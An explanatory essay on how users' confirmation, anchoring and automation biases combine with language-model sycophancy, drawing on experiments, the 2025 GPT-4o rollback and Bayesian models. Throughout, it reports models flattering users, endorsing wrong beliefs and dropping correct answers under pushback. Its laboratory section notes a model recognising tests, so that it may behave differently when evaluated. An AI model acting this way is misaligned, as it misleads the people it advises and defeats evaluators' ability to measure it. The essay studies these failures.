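# How human cognitive biases and AI sycophancy combine in decisions

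## Human biases, agreeable models and what compounding means

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in reply to text. Many people now consult one before making a decision. These people already have biases that psychologists have studied since the 1960s, and LLMs add another because they tend to agree with the user.

Suppose a manager is choosing between two candidates for a job. She liked the first in the interview, but the second has stronger references, which she has only skimmed. She tells a chatbot that she is leaning towards the first candidate, pastes in her interview notes and asks whether her reasoning holds up. The chatbot replies that her reasoning is sound, adds two more arguments for the same candidate and praises her process as careful, and she makes the offer that afternoon.

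The manager's choice is a hybrid decision, one that a person makes after consulting an AI system, and her preference for the first candidate is her initial leaning. In *When AI Amplifies the Biases of Its Users*, Chang and Grant (2026) place the user's biases before, during and after the prompt. The manager could have gone wrong at each point, when she formed her preference, worded her question and weighed the reply.

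AI advice can sway hiring decisions. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people in the United States used simulated AI recommendations to screen applicants for 16 kinds of job. Their choices mirrored the racial bias in the recommendations, even when that bias was moderate. The bias in that experiment came from the AI, whereas in the manager's case the AI repeats her own bias back to her, which makes it look like a second opinion.

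### The biases on the human side

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The manager seeks selectively when she pastes in only her interview notes. She interprets selectively if she reads a gap in the favoured CV as a sabbatical and the same gap in the other as a sign of trouble. The psychologist Peter Wason began the experimental study of this bias in 1960. He told participants that 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing further triples. Someone who guessed "numbers rising by two" would typically try 8, 10, 12, hear "yes", try another triple of the same sort and then announce the guess, which was wrong because the rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

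In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha coined the term "positive test strategy" for testing a hypothesis only on cases where it predicts a "yes". They also defended the strategy, because such a test can show that a hypothesis is wrong as long as the hypothesis covers some cases that the truth excludes. The strategy fails when the hypothesis is narrower than the truth, as in Wason's task, because every test then comes back "yes". People can make this mistake even when they have no wish to be proved right. If the manager asks for her favourite candidate's strengths, she will get a list of strengths, but she would have got one for the other candidate too.

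Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer or number you see. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic description in 1974. Their participants watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. If the manager has already scored her candidate eight out of ten, she will probably not move far from eight. If she puts the score in the prompt, the model has it too.

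Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking and to discount evidence against it. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research largely on pilots and their cockpit systems. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines the two kinds of error it produces. A person who acts on wrong advice makes an error of commission, and a person who overlooks a problem because the aid raised no alarm makes an error of omission. The manager makes the first kind if she acts on a wrong endorsement, and the second if the candidate's licence has lapsed and she never checks it because the reply did not mention licences. Overreliance, which means following wrong advice, covers only errors of commission. Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards because every sentence in the reply may be true.

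Confirmation bias and automation bias can both act on the same AI answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers written by a version of GPT-4 and let them research the questions online. Participants became more confident in the model's answers, including the incorrect ones. They may have accepted the model's answer first and then looked for evidence to support it.

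When the chatbot agrees with the manager, confirmation bias and automation bias would both lead her to accept its reply, so her acceptance does not reveal which bias is at work. The two would affect her response differently only when the chatbot disagrees with her, because confirmation bias would lead her to dismiss the objection and automation bias would lead her to defer to it. Such disagreements are rare with a chatbot that mostly agrees, which makes the two biases hard to distinguish.

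### Sycophancy: agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user believes or wants, at the expense of accuracy or balance. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra and a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues. Cotra worried about models that would do whatever made people happy in the short term, and Perez and colleagues observed models repeating users' preferred answers back to them.

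The definition depends largely on the clause about accuracy and balance, because agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count agreement as sycophantic only when the model validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment in a context that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Applying this test requires someone to judge first whether the user's claim was valid, which is easy for arithmetic and hard for a hiring decision. Researchers have also measured quite different behaviors under the name "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false facts, endorsement of the user's side in a personal conflict, support for the user's politics and failure to question how the user framed a request.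 A rate from a study of one of these behaviors is therefore little guide to the rate in a study of another.

Two forms of sycophancy are agreement, which endorses the user's claim or plan, and flattery, which praises the user. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and answers 5. The answer is sycophantic agreement and the compliment is sycophantic praise, and either could occur without the other. The researchers analysed only questions that the model answered correctly when the prompt expressed no view, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

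They then examined several open models for the patterns of activity that go with each behaviour. In one model's early layers, the patterns for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical (a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). By layer 25 the similarity had dropped to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat in later layers. Praise had a separate direction throughout. When the researchers artificially strengthened one of these directions, the matching behaviour increased and the others hardly changed. Training a model not to agree with false claims may therefore not reduce its flattery.

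Flattery also depends heavily on the subject. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, compared the praise in each reply with what the quality of the user's contribution and their likely ability would warrant. They found excessive praise in 15.1% of GPT-5.4's responses and 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 1.3% on economics questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning. Choosing between two job candidates is more like moral reasoning than economics, so averages over mixed tasks probably understate how much excessive praise the manager would get.

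Training on human approval favours sycophancy because people sometimes prefer answers that match their own views. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that such a match was among the best predictors of which of two responses a rater would choose. The preference is weaker than that finding might suggest, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a modest preference for validating responses in three datasets, often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

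The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it on April 28. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A fuller account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

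The checks before release also failed to catch the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. User approval is a poor test for sycophancy because a model can win approval by pleasing users too much.

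### An apparent puzzle

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine, and a sycophantic model defers to its user. The two seem as if they should cancel out, because a manager who defers to a chatbot that defers to her ends up with the decision she would have made alone. By this reasoning, a sycophantic model is useless but does no harm.

The calculation assumes that without the chatbot she would have decided at once. If that is true, the chatbot may have made no difference to her choice. But she might instead have read the second candidate's references, or asked a colleague who had disliked the first candidate. If she would have consulted an impartial adviser, the chatbot may have harmed the decision by replacing someone who could have corrected her. She may also come away more certain if she mistakes the model's agreement for an independent check.

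Claims that human bias and AI bias "compound" have the same problem, because the word has several meanings. The term "compound human-AI bias" comes from Nick von Felten and his colleagues in Switzerland. In *Beyond Isolation*, von Felten (2025) argued that researchers had mostly treated the two biases as separate problems and should study how they interact. He and his colleagues prefer "compound" to "amplification" because the biases might also interact in other ways. This section uses "compounding" only for harmful interactions, in which the joint error is larger than the separate errors would give, or the error grows because each round feeds the next. Even this narrower meaning leaves three different things to measure.

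### Compounding as a statistical interaction

Suppose researchers score how biased each person is (*H*), vary how sycophantic the model is (*S*) and record how often the resulting decisions are wrong. They can then fit

$$\text{error} = b_0 + b_1 H + b_2 S + b_3 (H \times S)$$

Here $b_0$ is the error rate of an unbiased person with an impartial model. The term $b_1$ is the error that human bias adds when the model is impartial, and $b_2$ is the error that sycophancy adds when the person is unbiased. The term $b_3$ is the extra error that appears only when both are present, and compounding means that $b_3$ is above zero. If $b_3$ is zero, the two effects add up without compounding, though the total may still be bad.

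A claim of compounding in this sense has to state its scale, because the same figures can show an interaction on one scale and none on another. In an invented example, the error rate is 10% with neither bias, 20% with human bias alone, 20% with sycophancy alone and 36% with both. Adding the separate effects predicts 30%, so $b_3$ is 6 percentage points and the biases compound. If the same figures are expressed as odds of a wrong decision against a right one, each bias on its own multiplies the odds by 2.25. Multiplying twice gives exactly the odds that correspond to 36%, so there is no interaction on this scale.

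Estimating $b_3$ requires decisions with known right answers. Researchers must also randomly assign people to models, and either measure each person's bias beforehand on a separate task or induce an initial leaning themselves. With four equal groups, the standard error of $b_3$ is twice that of the average effect of either bias, so estimating $b_3$ with the same precision takes about four times as many people.

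The experiment most closely tied to the term falls short of this. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue, before and after seeing a tool's advice. Each person worked through 60 cases with a tool trained on balanced data and 60 with one whose training data overrepresented dengue. The human bias they studied was base rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common each disease is. Advice from the skewed tool doubled the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold, compared with advice from the balanced one.

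That is an interaction between advice and training data. The equation does not include a measure of the human bias, and before any advice participants chose dengue less often than a cold, which suggests little neglect on that comparison. The analysis was exploratory, and the tool was a conventional classifier that could not adapt its answers to users' views. Participants also resisted the skewed tool. When they were wrong and it was right, they switched to its answer only 12% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the balanced tool. People can notice when a tool keeps returning dengue, but a tool that leans towards each user's own guess shows no such constant pattern.

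### Compounding as correlated errors

A second opinion is valuable because the adviser makes different mistakes. If two people each err independently on 20% of cases, both are wrong on 4% of cases. If they always err on the same cases, both are wrong on 20%, although neither has become less accurate. Compounding in this sense means that one party loses the ability to catch the other's errors.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared the errors of panels of three human raters with those of a model, Claude Sonnet, on 3,957 questions. Unaided panels were wrong on 37.5% of the questions and the model on 34.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13% of the questions, but both were wrong on 22%. Some of that overlap can occur without either influencing the other, since a question can be hard for both.

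On questions the model got wrong, unaided panels were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for panels that saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy was nearly the same (62.5% unaided and 61.7% assisted) because the assisted panels did better where the model was right. With a second form of assistance, built on Google's Gemini, overall accuracy rose to 64.5% while accuracy on the model's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Average accuracy can therefore improve while people get worse at catching the model's errors. These comparisons between conditions do not establish that the assistance caused the drop, but they show why to measure human accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong.

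In that study, any influence went from the model to the raters. In sycophancy, the user influences the model, which then repeats the user's error. To tell the two apart, researchers need the person's initial leaning, the model's answer to a neutral version of the question, its answer after the person has revealed a view, the final decision and the correct answer. Many experiments record only some of these. Without the neutral answer, researchers can't tell whether a model copied the manager's mistake or would have made it anyway.

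### Compounding as feedback

Feedback means that one round's output becomes the next round's input. The manager reads the first reply, writes back that she is now fairly sure, and asks for help with the offer letter. The model then bases its next answer partly on her firmer view. A small error can grow this way even if neither the manager nor the model is very biased in any single round.

The error can level off or keep growing. If each round passes on half of the previous round's shift, the total levels off at twice the first shift. If each round passes on more than it received, the error grows until something stops it. A single exchange isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a study must follow the same people over several rounds and record the person's belief and the model's answer each time. It also needs a comparison group in which the model does not receive the person's earlier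 messages, because people may become more confident in a view just by returning to it.

The dengue experiment showed half of such a loop, the tool's influence on people. Participants who used the skewed tool diagnosed dengue more often as the trials went on, even in the guesses they made before seeing its advice on each case, so its slant had carried over into their own judgment. Their answers had no effect on the tool's advice. A chatbot that keeps the conversation in its input adds the other half, because what the user says can affect its later replies.

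## How a user's belief changes the model's answer

A user can convey a belief to a model with or without stating it. The manager in the hiring example could write that she prefers the first candidate. She could also lead the model by asking only about that candidate's strengths, report selectively by pasting in only her interview notes, or push back when the reply favours someone else. All of these can move the answer towards her view, but a model can go along with some of them without being sycophantic.

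### How people phrase their questions

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) examined the wording of search queries in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and bitcoin, and then wrote a search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypotheses rated which way, if any, each term leaned. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic, and their direction tended to match the writer's prior belief, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.24.

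The correlation was 0.34 when 713 other people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had worded their query to confirm what they believed, and leaving out that 8% barely changed the result, so most people who slant a query apparently don't mean to.

These relationships are weak. With a correlation of 0.34, prior belief accounts for about 12% of the variation in wording, and most of the search terms on the six set topics were neutral. A slanted query can have a larger effect. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". On nuclear energy, gas prices and crime rates, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers also acknowledged the opposing view. The study used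 GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

Slanted results can also affect what people do. In a laboratory study, 346 students searched Google for the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of the students who had searched for benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

The researchers supplied the slant in both experiments. To see how much people's own wording matters, they had 751 people rate their beliefs about caffeine and then search Google, either with their own term or with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point of prior belief predicted 0.64 extra points of belief afterwards among people who used their own terms, and 0.55 among those who used the balanced one. The direction of the search term accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64, so most of what kept people's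 beliefs in place was something other than their wording.

All of this can happen without sycophancy. If someone asks for the benefits of caffeine, an impartial model that takes the question literally would list them. It would likewise list only strengths if the manager used a positive test strategy and asked only for her favourite's strengths.

### A changed verdict or one-sided support

The manager's belief can affect the reply in two ways. The model may recommend the first candidate when it would have recommended the second under a neutral prompt. Or it may recommend the same candidate either way but change its supporting points, leaving out its reservations. Researchers can detect a changed recommendation by running the neutral prompt as well. One-sided support is harder to measure, because a test that scores only the final answer will miss it.

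*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) measured a form of one-sided support using six scenarios about organisations adopting generative AI. Each scenario included a correlation that could not establish cause and effect, for example because there was no control group. Four models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7) received the same figures in two kinds of prompt. They withheld a causal conclusion in 91.7% to 100% of trials when asked for academic scrutiny, but in 6.7% to 18.3% when asked for practical advice. When the practical prompts asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, only one of the 200 replies withheld a causal conclusion.

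The models could have given the warning, since most produced it after a one-line request to reconsider the causal relationships. It is debatable whether leaving it out is sycophantic, because someone who asks for a recommendation hasn't asked for a critique of the data. Okumura counts it as a subtle form of sycophancy, in which the model suits the user by shifting the limits of what it can responsibly claim. That seems right when the missing warning could have changed the decision. A manager who asks how to present a policy's success to the board has assumed that the policy caused the success, and a model that omits the warning doesn't question that assumption.

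A verdict can also change while the reasoning stays as it was. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a model's written reasoning often argues for one conclusion and the final line then gives the opposite. A user who reads only the final line would have no sign of the conflict. The paper describes sycophancy by a rate, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1. At 0 the model always reports its own view, and at 1 it always follows the user. If a model is right with probability $a$ when the user expresses no view, and the user is wrong, its accuracy should then fall to

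$$(1-\lambda)\,a$$

This is a simplification, since a wrong opinion might also cause a model to make errors that don't match that opinion, but it allows a rough comparison of models with different starting accuracies.

### Patients attached to a wrong diagnosis

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, combined a stated opinion with selective reporting. They used 1,273 four-option multiple-choice cases in the style of the United States medical licensing exam, with GPT-4o-mini playing the patient. In the standard consultations, the patient described the case fully and accurately. In the biased ones, the patient believed a wrong answer throughout and stressed the facts that fitted it, while still mentioning the facts that did not, with less emphasis.

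The model under test did not see the exam text. It talked to the patient for three rounds, then chose one of the four options based on the whole conversation. Each model completed every case three times in each condition. The last column of the table gives the fall in accuracy as a share of the model's standard accuracy. This share is the estimate of $\lambda$ from the formula above.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Accuracy with biased patient | Fall (percentage points) | Fall as share of standard accuracy |
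|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 | 32% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 | 42% |

Accuracy fell by about 7 to 39 percentage points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo ended at the level of random guessing. Conversation alone did not cause the losses, because accuracy in the standard consultations was within 6 points of accuracy on the written questions. The cases also remained solvable with biased patients. The reasoning model o1-mini, which the researchers mainly used to judge other models' consultations, dropped only from 87.2% to 85.1% when it talked to the patients itself.

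The errors also leaned towards the patient's belief. Among wrong answers in the biased consultations, the share that matched it ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with 33.3%, the share expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. That benchmark is probably too low. They had given the patient the wrong answer that looked most plausible and misleading, so it would probably account for more than a third of errors even if the patient had no opinion.

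For GPT-3.5 Turbo this objection doesn't matter much. It made 360 errors per 1,000 cases in the standard consultations and 750 in the biased ones, of which about 608 matched the patient's belief. Even if all 360 standard errors had fallen on that same option, they would leave about 250 matching errors unexplained. Gemini 1.5 Pro made about 160 matching errors per 1,000 cases, compared with 272 total errors in the standard consultations. Its share of matching errors could therefore come from the option's own appeal, and the 7-point fall in accuracy is better evidence that the patient influenced it.

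All six models are old. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 date from 2024, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is older. The patients were simulations that used textbook terms and never wavered, and Zuo and colleagues describe the design as a stress test that may overstate the harm in ordinary consultations. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the patient's stated belief from that of the slanted account. Every biased patient was wrong, whereas real patients are sometimes right about what they have, so the experiment measured the harm of listening to them but not the benefit.

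### Wrong hints on misleading problems

Some problems mislead both people and models. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 50 standard probability exercises and 20 counterintuitive ones. Average accuracy was 0.96 on the standard set and 0.59 on the counterintuitive set.

One of the counterintuitive problems is a variant of the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another, and the contestant may switch. The contestant should switch in the classic version, where they want a car, but should stay in the variant, where they want one particular sheep. Several models still answered "switch". A user who half-remembers the classic puzzle would make the same mistake, so the user and the model could share an error before either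 influenced the other.

The researchers then added a wrong hint in the user's voice, beginning "My take", in three versions. A wrong answer with no argument, of the kind human intuition tends to produce, reduced accuracy by an average of 11% relative to each model's own score. The same answer with a fallacious argument reduced it by 7%. When both the answer and the argument came from another model that had got the problem wrong, accuracy fell by 34%.

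The human-style argument may have misled the models less than the bare answer because it contained a flaw they could find, though the difference is small for a set of 20 problems. Avena and colleagues suggest that the model-written hints had a large effect because models' arguments share a style and structure, which makes them persuasive to other models. But that version also used different wrong answers, which had already convinced a strong model, and this could also explain the effect. Either way, the situation is realistic, because people do paste one chatbot's reply into another as their own view.

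Hints affected every model, and step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection. This seems at odds with o1-mini's resistance to the biased patients. One possible explanation is that o1-mini was usually right about the medical cases, whereas many models were already unreliable on the probability problems. A hint more easily changes an answer when the model is uncertain. The experiment can't show whether the effects of misleading problems and misleading users compound in the statistical sense, because it didn't test the same kinds of hint on the standard exercises.

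### Pushback after an answer

Unlike the other routes, pushback comes after the model has answered, so researchers can compare its first answer with its second. In a 2023 experiment, Philippe Laban and colleagues had ten models complete classification tasks, then challenged them with phrases such as "Are you sure?" that offered no argument. On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time and their accuracy fell by 17%.

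*SycEval*, a 2025 study by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, used stronger challenges. The researchers asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions on mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers with rebuttals that ranged from a simple contradiction to one with a citation. They reported sycophancy in 58% of cases. That included about 44% in which the model moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and about 15% in which it moved from a right answer to a wrong one. Only the moves to a wrong answer clearly fit the definition of sycophancy used here, and rebuttals with citations led to the most of them. A model has some reason to take a citation seriously, so a false citation can do more harm than a bare contradiction.

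### When moving towards the user is correct

Users often know things that the model does not, and their opinions can be evidence. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the model should move. If $X$ is the claim that the first candidate is the better hire, then

$$\frac{P(X \mid \text{opinion})}{P(\text{not } X \mid \text{opinion})} = \frac{P(X)}{P(\text{not } X)} \times \frac{P(\text{opinion} \mid X)}{P(\text{opinion} \mid \text{not } X)}$$

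Suppose that, based on the files alone, the first candidate has a 40% chance of being the better hire, and that the manager picks the better of two candidates 70% of the time. Her preference for the first candidate multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, which raises the chance to about 61%, so the model should switch its recommendation to the first candidate. If she picks correctly only 55% of the time, the chance rises to about 45%, and the model should keep recommending the second.

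Her opinion has this value only if it rests on something the model does not already have, such as her impression of how the candidate handled a difficult question. If her view comes entirely from the notes she pasted in, the model has already taken them into account, and adjusting its answer again would count them twice. The model should also give the notes somewhat less weight if she chose them because they favoured her candidate. When a user pushes back, a new fact or a sound argument should likewise shift the model's answer. "Are you sure?" provides a little information if people challenge wrong answers more often than right ones, but repeating the same objection a third time adds almost none.

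In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate sycophancy from the legitimate use of a user's opinion as evidence. They asked models how likely an outcome was under three prompts. One contained no opinion, one said a named third person believed the outcome would occur, and one said the user believed it. The tasks included forecasting how conversations would end and judging whether actions were moral. A model that treated opinions purely as evidence should change its estimate about equally for the third person and the user, so the researchers counted any extra change for the user as sycophancy.

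Every model tested moved further toward the user's opinion than toward the third person's, but the size of the gap varied greatly. GPT-4o-mini moved by 0.40 in log odds for the user, enough to take a probability from 50% to about 60%, and by 0.32 for the third person. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, moved by 0.55 toward the user's opinion and slightly away from the third person's. A test that compared only the user's opinion with no opinion would have made the two models look fairly similar.

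The method assumes that the user and the third person are equally well informed. That is reasonable when the prompt identifies the third person only by a common first name and the user only as "I". But the manager has met the candidate, so a model would be right to give her view more weight than a stranger's.

*When Truth Is Overridden*, a 2025 paper by Keyu Wang and colleagues, found that models agreed more often with beliefs phrased as "I believe" than as "they believe". Telling the models that the user was an expert made almost no difference. This suggests that they were not weighing the user's opinion as evidence, because an expert's opinion should have counted for more.

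Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. They asked each model how likely the outcome was before it saw a piece of evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true or false. They used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability these answers implied, then compared it with the one the model gave. With direct questioning, adding the user's opinion changed the average error by between -0.03 and +0.06, approximately, on a scale from 0 to 1.

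When a model had given the evidence too little weight, the error tended to fall because the user's opinion pushed the model in the right direction. When a model had already gone too far, a further push in the same direction increased the error. Sycophancy can therefore make an answer more accurate by accident. This second measure is also strict in that the calculated probability leaves out the user's opinion, so a model gets no credit for treating that opinion as evidence.

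### Measurements by the laboratories

AI companies now report on sycophancy when they release models. Anthropic describes it as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but also found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A model can give the user's view too little weight as well as too much, so a sycophancy score needs a companion measure of how often the model resists users who are right.

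A further weakness of scores from a company's own tests is that models can sometimes recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. According to the post, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The audit covered behaviour in general, so the 43% does not measure sycophancy. But if a model agrees less when it suspects a test, its score will understate how much it agrees with ordinary users.

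Outside tests are a useful check and can compare companies, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with 102 models, but they go out of date quickly. The experiments by Okumura and by Avena and colleagues are both from June 2026, and the models used in them predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

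## How one-sided evidence raises confidence without adding knowledge

A one-sided reply can mislead someone even if every statement in it is true and she reasons perfectly from it. If a chatbot lists four strengths of the manager's favourite candidate, each may be real and may give her some reason to prefer that candidate. She goes wrong only if she takes the list for a fair sample of what the files contain. Two papers from February 2026 use mathematical models to study the effects of that one mistake. Both assume a user without confirmation bias, so they show how much harm a sycophantic chatbot could do even to people who don't have that bias.

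### Evidence made to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat each reply as a sample of evidence. A user has seen some initial data, $d_0$, and gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $p(h \mid d_0)$. She picks one hypothesis, $h^*$, at random according to those probabilities and tells the chatbot. The chatbot replies with new data, $d_1$, and she updates with Bayes' rule:

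$$p(h \mid d_0, d_1) = \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)}$$

An impartial chatbot ignores the user's guess $h^*$ and draws $d_1$ from the process that actually produces the data. Over many rounds, she comes to favour whichever hypothesis best predicts that process. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws $d_1$ from $p(d \mid h^*)$, so the data look as they would if her guess were right. She doesn't know this and updates as she would with the impartial chatbot.

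To find the average effect, imagine many users who start with the same beliefs. A share $p(h^* \mid d_0)$ of them will state each hypothesis, so the chance that a randomly chosen user receives the data $d_1$ is

$$\sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0)$$

This is the same sum as the denominator in Bayes' rule. The average updated belief is each possible updated belief multiplied by this chance, added up over all possible data. The two sums cancel, which leaves

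$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = \sum_{d_1} p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0) = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible data under any one hypothesis add up to 1. So on average, the users believe what they believed before they consulted the chatbot, and the same argument applies to every later round.

Individual beliefs do change, however. Suppose 1,000 managers each think there is a 60% chance that candidate A is the better hire, but B is actually better. Each piece of evidence favours the better candidate with probability 3/5. About 600 managers tell the chatbot they think A is better, and about 400 say B. A typical manager in the first group receives six pieces of evidence for A and four for B in ten rounds, which raises her confidence in A from 60% to 77%. A typical manager in the second group reaches 60% confidence in B after ten rounds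 and 77% after twenty.

If all the managers keep to their first guess, about 600 eventually become almost certain of A and about 400 almost certain of B. The average belief in A is still 60%, but nobody is unsure any more. An impartial chatbot would have convinced nearly all of them of B.

Every update in this example is correct for someone who thinks the evidence is impartial. The model is an extreme case, though, because its chatbot takes all its evidence from the user's guess and so passes on no information about the world. A real chatbot would also include some facts that it would have mentioned whatever the user guessed, and these would move the average belief towards the truth.

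### The 2-4-6 task with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a version of the 2-4-6 task. In the original study, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960), six of 29 psychology students gave the right rule at their first attempt. Those six had tried eight number triples on average, with nearly two that contradicted their current idea for every one that fitted it. The 22 whose first answer was wrong had averaged fewer than four triples, with about one that contradicted their idea for every four that fitted. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, their next triple still fitted the rejected rule more than half the time.

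In the new version, the chatbot supplied the triples and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. The researchers recruited 557 participants online to talk to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Everyone saw 2, 4, 6 first. In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis, rated how likely it was to be right from 0 to 100, and then received a new triple from the chatbot. The researchers used five sets of instructions for the chatbot.

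| Version | Triples from the chatbot | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even triples | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Obeyed the rule but broke the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | The model's own choice, with instructions to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Obeyed the rule and fitted the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% |
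| Default | The model's own choice, with no instructions about how to choose | 5.9% |

Between the first and third rounds, confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming version and by 5.4 points in the default one. It fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming version and by 56.8 points in the random one. Participants who had the confirming version and never found the rule still became 10.5 points more confident.

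The large fall in confidence in the random version was appropriate, because someone who thinks the numbers rise by two should drop the idea after seeing 40, 12, 88. About 70% of the random group also failed to find the rule, but they ended up much less sure of their wrong answers, and people who know they are unsure can still look for more evidence.

### How well the experiment supports the model

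The fivefold gap in discovery between the random and default versions is the most striking result, and it is statistically clear (a difference of 23.6 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0). However, the researchers had not planned that comparison. In one of their planned tests, discovery differed by only 5.7 points between the confirming and disconfirming versions, which was not statistically significant (p = .143). In another, the default version did worse than the disconfirming one, but the difference was only narrowly significant (p = .043, one-sided).

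The results on confidence are much stronger. The confirming and disconfirming groups differed by about 30 points in the predicted direction, or roughly one standard deviation. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that confirming examples keep people confident, but weaker evidence that they stop people from finding the answer.

Batista and Griffiths also report that the default and confirming versions were statistically equivalent. They treated the versions as equivalent if discovery rates differed by less than 11.9 percentage points, twice the default group's rate, and confidence by less than 11.3 points, twice the default group's rise. The tests therefore rule out only large differences between an ordinary chatbot and one instructed to confirm.

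In the random version, 16.1% of participants left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming version. People may have been more likely to give up when the examples kept contradicting them. This difference can't explain the main results, though. Even if everyone who left the random group had stayed, failed to find the rule and kept the same confidence, about a quarter of the group would still have found the rule, and the group's average confidence would still have fallen by nearly 48 points.

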